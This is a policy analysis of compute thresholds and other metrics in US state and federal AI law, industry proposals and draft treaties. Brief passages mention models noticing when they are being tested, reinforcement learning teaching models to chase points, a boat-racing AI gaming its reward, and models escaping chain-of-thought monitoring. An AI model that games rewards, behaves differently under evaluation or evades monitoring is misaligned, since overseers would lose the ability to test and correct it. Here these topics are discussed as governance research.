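Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the order set a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It gave no reason for the 10^26 figure. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

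A week before the revocation, the department's export office had used 10^26 again in the "diffusion rule", which required a licence to export model weights (the trained parameters). The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and any private model less capable than the best public one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as public models improved, without an amendment. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

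Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener used the 10^26 threshold. The table's information on SB 1047 comes from a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and its information on SB 53 comes from the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Text | Threshold | What else must be true | Main duties | Who could change the number |
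|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Nothing | Report training, security and safety tests to the government | Commerce Secretary |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety plan and shutdown capability before training, outside audits | A state agency, by yearly regulation from 2027 |
| Diffusion rule (January 2025, rescinded) | 10^26 | Weights not public, and model better than the best public one | Licence to export the weights | Commerce Department, by rule |
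| SB 53 (in force since 2026) | 10^26 | Nothing for basic duties, company revenue over $500 million for the rest | Basic: report on each new model, report serious incidents. Large companies: also publish a safety framework and risk assessments | The legislature, with yearly advice from an agency |

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two tests as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. After negotiations with Governor Hochul, the final version followed SB 53 and replaced the cost test with $500 million in company revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier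 AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, a requirement California had dropped from SB 53. The states have changed the duties and the size test, but New York kept California's compute threshold in both versions of its law.

### Why the number outlived the order

The wording of SB 1047 is good evidence that its drafters worked from the executive order. Both texts use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Both define a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen that phrase and those numbers independently.

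By the time Trump revoked the order, California had an earlier bill of its own to copy from, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists SB 1047 among the inspirations for SB 53, along with the EU's AI Act and a report by experts whom Governor Newsom had appointed. The experts had pointed to the EU's threshold of 10^25, but California kept 10^26. The committee knew the number but got the metric wrong in the same analysis, which gives SB 1047's threshold in operations "per second" when it is a total number of operations.

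Legislators did give some reasons for covering few developers. In June 2024 the Assembly committee noted that SB 1047's compute threshold was about ten times what any existing model had used. It told critics that the bill's requirements were not onerous, partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. The findings in SB 53 more explicitly describe the aim as following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". These reasons support exempting most developers, but a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have done that about as well.

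Consistency between jurisdictions was another motive. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. SB 53 requires the agency that reviews its definitions to align its advice with any definition in federal law, as long as that fits the purposes of the act.

Anthropic has also acknowledged copying numbers from existing law, though not the 10^26 threshold. In October 2026 Politico published the company's draft federal bill, which would let a court block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, explained that the company had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable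 and Troubling*).

The rest of the explanation is inference. At first, few companies had a reason to oppose a threshold that no known model had reached. Drafters who used 10^26 could cite the White House, and later California, instead of having to defend a new number such as 3 × 10^25. They could copy the number just as easily after the order was revoked and lost its legal force.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 fits this account. He criticised the metric, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties. The experts' report and the revenue test may have helped to persuade him, but SB 1047's heavier duties were probably the main obstacle.

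### From an agency that decides to one that advises

The first version of SB 1047 took into account that better training methods could reduce the compute a model needs. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. A developer that matched the 2024 standard with a tenth of the compute would still have had to comply. The test would have been awkward to apply because somebody would have had to predict how a hypothetical 2024 model would score. Later versions dropped the comparison and added the $100 million cost test.

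The Assembly committee then proposed that a new state agency update the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027. Like Heim and Koessler, it thought the number might need to move in either direction. The agency would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and aim the threshold at the models most likely to enable serious harm.

The agency could not have changed the $100 million test, however, which would have limited its power to lower the threshold. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, models below 7.2 × 10^25 would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million. If the rental price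 had halved, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the cost test would have exempted some models above the original threshold. The committee saw this problem and accepted that the legislature might have to fix it.

The bill that Newsom vetoed still included a power to update its definitions. The official summary on Legiplex, a site that tracks legislation, describes yearly regulations that needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the final bill allowed updates to its definitions only for inflation, but this appears to be a mistake.

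Arnold and Bernardo were right in their broader warning about updating. In comments on the experts' draft report in April 2025, they called it "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete, and predicted that legislators would leave updating out of future bills unless somebody championed it. Companies dislike surprises, legislators worry that an agency will stretch a law beyond its purpose, and the agency may lack the expertise to update the threshold.

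In their final report, published in June 2025, the experts advised policymakers to create ways to update the numbers in a law and "also to change the metrics altogether". The Assembly committee quotes this passage. Earlier versions of SB 53 partly did this by letting California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power in response to the bill's opponents and instead gave the state's Department of Technology an advisory role.

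SB 53 requires the department to review the definitions of "frontier model" (which contains the compute threshold), "frontier developer", and "large frontier developer" (which contains the revenue test) every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

Suppose the department recommends 10^25 in its first report. A legislator would have to introduce a bill, both houses would have to pass it by September 2027, and the governor would have until October to sign or veto it. Most California laws take effect the following January, so the new threshold would start in 2028. An agency that could change the threshold itself would still need time to consult the public, but it could probably finish months earlier and would not need a majority in either house. During a one-year wait, the compute needed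 to reach a given ability would fall by nearly half at the slowest published estimate and by five sixths at the fastest.

An agency with the power to update the definitions may not use it, as the European Commission has not so far. There is also a reasonable argument for having elected legislators decide which companies a law covers. But SB 53 already contains much of what Arnold and Bernardo suggested to limit an agency's discretion. It states what each definition is for (the first must cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development"), requires consultation and sets a yearly date for review, yet it gives no agency the power to change the definitions.

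The criteria for the review also favour the present metric. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three, while a capability test does badly on at least the first. The text allows the department to recommend criteria based on capabilities, as the experts had wanted and the Assembly committee expected. But a department that follows the listed criteria closely will find it easier to recommend changing the compute threshold than replacing compute as the metric.

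### The fight over 10^25

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply federal rules to models above 10^25 only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

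Four invented companies show how this differs from SB 53. For simplicity, each company's revenue comes entirely from AI.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large, efficient developer | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Not covered | Covered |
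| Rich laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
| Mid-sized developer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $100 million | $600 million | Basic duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposal would cover large companies that train efficiently, closing the gap that its later disclosure of its training compute revealed. But the proposal is not stricter for everyone, since the mid-sized developer in the last row has duties under SB 53 and would have none under the proposal.

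David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, criticized the draft bill's 10^25 threshold on 17 October, the day after Politico published the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

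Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, points out that a company must meet both the compute threshold and the size test, so most start-ups that train models are exempt. It lists only five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list is probably too short, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and spend far more than $1 billion on AI, but even with them added, most of Silicon Valley would be exempt.

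This reply holds for the June proposal, and also for the draft bill if the bill contains the same size test. It probably does, since Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June proposals into legislative language, and a company spokesperson told reporters much the same, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Sacks's objection still has some force because he says "eventually." The size test uses fixed dollar amounts, and AI revenue is growing fast. A start-up that earns $50 million and triples its revenue every year would pass $500 million in a little over two years. It would no longer be small by then, but it would have to set up safety reports and outside evaluations while competing with companies that already had them. Huxiu makes a similar point about latecomers and thinks the draft serves Anthropic's commercial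 interests. Raising the dollar amounts over time would address this concern better than raising the compute threshold, which would also exempt the large, efficient developer.

Sacks's comparison with leading models also looks weaker because Anthropic disclosed, within days of his second statement, that it had trained some of its frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The gap for those models is less than tenfold.

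Safety advocates disliked the draft for nearly opposite reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department could never set standards for outside evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. This conflicts with Anthropic's request a year earlier that regulators be able to update the rules. The same rigidity seems likely to apply to the compute threshold. If so, the bill would replace state thresholds, which each state can change, with a federal one that only Congress could change.

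Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its bill that would override state laws, after calling the wording "not precise enough". Cimino also wrote that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds the company had taken from California. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would override the same state laws, although Hashim considers it the stronger bill. If either bill passes in its present form, Congress will decide the future of California's threshold before the state's own reviews have had much time to work.

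### Locked in, or just young?

SB 53 is meant to cover models at the frontier, and people probably already know of a better threshold for that purpose. Most of the act's duties apply model by model. A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases that model, but not when it releases a more capable one that took 8 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 and keeping the revenue test for the heavier duties would close much of this gap. Small developers with models between the two thresholds would then have the basic duties, unless the legislature exempted them. Replacing compute with another measure is further off, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

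Switching to 10^25 would be fairly easy. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and developers that sell in Europe already have to track the EU's 10^25 threshold. No treaty, market or long statistical record depends on the American threshold. This is the largest difference from the 100-year global warming potential, which countries had built into their targets and trading schemes.

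Blocking a change is easier than it would have been under the order or SB 1047, because opponents can stop a bill in committee, in either house or at the governor's desk. They could do the same in New York and Illinois. They have already used such influence once, when the legislature removed the Attorney General's power. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups wanted amendments. It is unclear which of them asked for the amendment that removed the power. The states' preference for a common standard could also delay a change, because the first state to lower its threshold would no longer match the others.

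Any company whose best models fall below 10^26 benefits from the current threshold. Anthropic is the clearest example, but it is asking for a lower one. Industry groups have a more general interest in denying regulators the power to revise the threshold. Here, unlike with the 100-year horizon, there is a legislative record showing that opposition weakened the revision procedure.

The number itself can still be changed. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not taken effect, and no legislature has yet rejected a recommendation to revise the threshold. The weaker procedure for revising it is more worrying, since a legislature that must pass a new bill for every change will probably make fewer changes. California's legislature seems to have expected to return to the subject, because SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,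 may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

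## Metrics proposed for limits on AI development and for an AI treaty

The compute thresholds in EU and American law determine which developers have to test and report on their models. In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss stricter limits, which developers would not cross until they could do so safely. Nobody has settled how to measure such limits. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss had serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Other researchers would rather limit how much compute companies use for research, and people who draft treaties have mostly chosen training compute.

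### OpenAI's proposal

Before a language model reads each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum of ln(p)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/4, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity on text that wasn't used in training, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

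In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining produces a model's intelligence and that most other techniques only harness it. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an internal model from November, according to 机器之心 and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

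*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then, partly because models will be better at noticing when they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). He does not propose a level or start date for the first limit.

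Developers may not have long to choose. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. By comparison, the EU's Parliament and Council have three months just to object to a new compute threshold.

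### The weaknesses Pachocki named

Pachocki himself named four problems with loss as a metric, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is not tied to tests that people can act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

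The comparison problem comes partly from how companies divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln(p) is 9 for both. If one company splits the passage into 9 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference. Companies would also need to test on the same text, but Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could put together a shared test set fairly easily.

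A particular loss is harder to interpret. An official who reads that a model has reached a loss of 0.70 can't tell whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Loss also can't fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable for any reader, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried by either problem, because they think there are already enough reasons to slow down without waiting for a particular number.

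The most serious weakness of a limit on pretraining alone is that it leaves out later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws relied on the growth of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. Then in 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again. Such a limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress for nearly three years and caught much more of it in the fourth year.

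### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan agrees that developers need shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he argues that a limit on loss could stop a weaker model and allow a stronger one, and OpenAI's models provide an example. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, as 机器之心 reports them.

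| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

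Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with little downside, such as by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Neither would necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To score worse on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat deliberately, which auditors could detect more easily. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

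An auditor would catch that trick at once, but may find it much harder to tell whether an unusual training method is a trick. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Zach Stein-Perlman replied to him on LessWrong that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Heim and Koessler saw a protection in training compute, because using less of it usually means a weaker model. If Kaplan is right, loss lacks that protection.

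Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. In an automated test of misbehaviour, where lower is better, four recent Claude models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest and weakest base model to the strongest. This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes, because it covers only four models from one company, and the best-behaved was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

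A safety argument also supports Pachocki's side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measure: the finished model's abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work people still oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could test models before release. Since Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", the two companies disagree more about how much should depend on loss than about whether to use it. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would also need a rule for when the measures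 give conflicting results. Under Kaplan's approach, a model like GPT-4.5 might set off the early warning while a stronger model like o3 did not.

A delay avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to measure ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also discussed a delay in which a company would wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research. An inspector would only have to determine when the research began and count the days, but a fixed delay would be the same for a small improvement as for a dangerous one.

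### A flawed limit now or a better one later

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

Their main concern is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from fully using them. Suppose those methods triple training efficiency each year. After two years under a limit, a company would have a ninefold improvement in reserve. It could use much of it as soon as the limit ended, and a competitor that stole the methods could use it earlier. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some kind of reserve. They think the time gained is usually worth it, especially if companies lift the limit gradually or never lift it.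 They also warn that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers. That AI could then help build still smarter ones without breaking the limit.

They nevertheless support adopting the limit, hoping that companies could amend it as its faults became clear. They recognise that a weak standard might crowd out better ones, because companies that had accepted it might feel they had done enough, but they think the benefit of a first standard most likely outweighs this risk.

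Earlier metrics only partly support that hope. The ozone treaty's parties tightened their schedules within a few years, and American officials repeatedly raised the export threshold for computers, but both were mostly changing numbers rather than the metrics themselves. A loss limit's worst fault is that it ignores reinforcement learning, and companies would have to add another metric to correct that. Export officials took eleven years to replace MTOPS after a study they relied on had called it a poor benchmark. A few companies with a voluntary standard could move much faster, but any of them could refuse. Larsen and colleagues want an independent body to settle disputes, but Pachocki's essay doesn't specify one.

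The early reaction gives some reason to worry about crowding out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. He linked it to the White House Accord, under which AI companies had promised to develop safety standards. Davidmanheim saw accounts friendly to OpenAI defending the idea at length within hours, although OpenAI employees said it wasn't yet a specific proposal. He objected that critics shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair. If companies adopt a loss limit first, people who want to limit reinforcement learning will have to explain why that rule needs adjusting.

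### Limiting what companies use compute for

Five days before Pachocki's essay, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed limiting the compute used to make AI more capable. Larsen also worked on the AI Futures analysis, so its preference for other limits is not an independent endorsement of this one.

Each company would record every job it runs on its chips, including the number of chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code or model involved. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sort the jobs by purpose. Capabilities work includes training a stronger model, preparing its data, and running experiments to improve the training method. It also includes safety research that makes models more capable. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly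 chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the results.

In an invented example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities work when nothing limits it. When it is slowing down, it spends 20% on capabilities work and 51% on serving customers. A limit on compute for capabilities work would address the main problem Larsen and colleagues found in a loss limit, because researchers with less compute for experiments would also discover better methods more slowly.

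A limit on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities work would weaken as the company bought more chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and cuts its capabilities work from 66 units to 20. If its compute then grows fourfold in a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending has grown, 20% would be 80 units, more than it used before the limit. To remain as strict, the limit would have to be a steadily falling share or a fixed amount of compute.

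The classification would also cause disputes. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities research and other work is hard to draw, and that the basic version of their method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies could label research as something else or rent chips that don't appear in their records. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra checks, even if companies tried to cheat, but nobody has yet tested that estimate on an AI company under such a limit.

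Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic presented the figures as a snapshot and expected them to change if companies agreed to slow down together. A voluntary snapshot is useful for working out definitions while little depends on them, but outsiders learn less from it than they would from a regular, audited report.

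Inspectors may also learn more than they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. That may be enough for a reader who trusts METR, but a rival government would probably want to see the evidence.

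### Compute caps in draft treaties

Distrust between governments is a strong argument for measuring compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips and calculate the maximum number of operations they could have performed. To check a model's loss, inspectors would have to run the model or watch someone run it, and be sure it was the right model. Governments are unlikely to let a rival do that with their most valuable models. Even with a chip count, inspectors would still need to find out how the chips are being used, since the same chips can train a model or run one for customers.

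An open letter organised by Tolga Bilge in 2023 called for worldwide thresholds on training compute, with a procedure to lower them as algorithms improved. That year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, whose main provision bans AI systems above an agreed compute threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published a more detailed draft in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban later training, such as reinforcement learning, above 10^23 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24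 FLOP. The 10^24 cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one, both of which trigger duties rather than bans. The agreement would prohibit training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which requires 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at full speed would take two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. Anyone who hid a group that small would have trouble exceeding the cap.

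More efficient training would gradually remove that safety margin. A technical body under the agreement could revise the thresholds, and it would have to lower them to keep the same abilities out of reach. The table applies the three rates of progress used earlier for the American threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
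| None | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days |

At the fastest rate, a hidden group of 16 chips could break the new cap in less than a week, so inspectors would have to track much smaller groups, including many in universities and ordinary businesses. Lowering the cap therefore keeps the metric in line with ability but makes it much harder to verify, even though compute was chosen mainly because it was easy to verify. Each reduction would also restrict more people who had been free to use their chips, giving them good reason to resist it.

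To slow this process, MIRI's draft would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban worked, the cap would need to fall much less. But a few researchers can test a new idea on a handful of chips, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

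### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but their public announcements don't set a metric for limiting it. After President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel and wants the two countries to coordinate further on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

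The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

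An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. That definition is easier to change than a cap because no country's chips or models depend on it. The governments have not announced a compute cap, a limit on loss or a system of inspections, so they can still choose one or more of these without renegotiating an existing limit.

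## How to write a metric so that it can be revised

Before governments agree on an AI metric, they can decide how they will revise it. Few of the methods are new. Legislators have used some for decades to regulate pollution, chemicals and exports, while others have appeared only in a vetoed bill or a proposal.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes the term "misspecification" from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to finish the race quickly. Instead, it drove in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly. The reward was misspecified because points were a poor proxy for winning. A law is misspecified in the same sense when its proxy fails to serve the law's purpose, either because the drafters were careless or because technology changed.

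The table shows how far each remedy has got.

| Device | Outside AI | In AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated beside the number | Common in American statutes | SB 53 |
| Delegated power to change it | Export controls | EU AI Act, not yet used |
| Scheduled review | US air-quality standards | SB 53, as advice only |
| Expiry date | US export control law | SB 1047, vetoed |
| Relative threshold | Suggested for computer exports | EU guidelines on modified models |
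| Metrics joined by "or" | Chip export rule of 2023 | Executive Order 14110, revoked |
| Designation of single models | US chemicals law, in reverse | EU AI Act |
| Old and new metrics side by side | Optional in climate reports | No known example |
| Treaty change by qualified vote | Ozone treaty | No known example |

### A purpose in the law, a number in a regulation

American air-quality law is a rare case of a government replacing a metric instead of just updating its value. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect people's health and lets the agency choose how to measure each pollutant. The EPA first limited soot and dust by the total amount of particles in the air. Studies then linked illness most strongly to the smaller particles, so the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set a limit for those under 2.5. *Planned adaptation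 in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) cites estimates that together credit particle limits with about two thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

A legislature that wants a metric to be replaceable should probably put the purpose in the statute and the metric in a regulation. Congress wrote MTOPS, a metric for computer exports, into the 1998 act itself, and the Commerce Department then argued that only a new law could remove it.

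Arnold and Bernardo would also use a law's purpose to limit later changes. For example, the law could say that updates may cover only "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain". An agency could then lower the threshold, but couldn't extend a law about extreme risks to every chatbot.

A purpose clause helps less when the number is clear. The court in the MP3 player case followed the home-taping law's definition even though it knew that doing so would severely weaken the law. A judge who thinks SB 53 should cover an efficient frontier model can't read 10^26 as 10^25. The misspecification article recommends purpose clauses but concedes little empirical evidence exists on whether they work. Purpose clauses are probably most useful to an official who already has the power to change the number.

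### Power to change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act states the purpose of the Commission's power to amend the thresholds. The Commission is to amend them when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", as quoted in JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Drafters elsewhere have to decide how broad to make such a power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department choose the whole "set of technical conditions" for reporting. SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the amounts of compute in an otherwise fixed definition.

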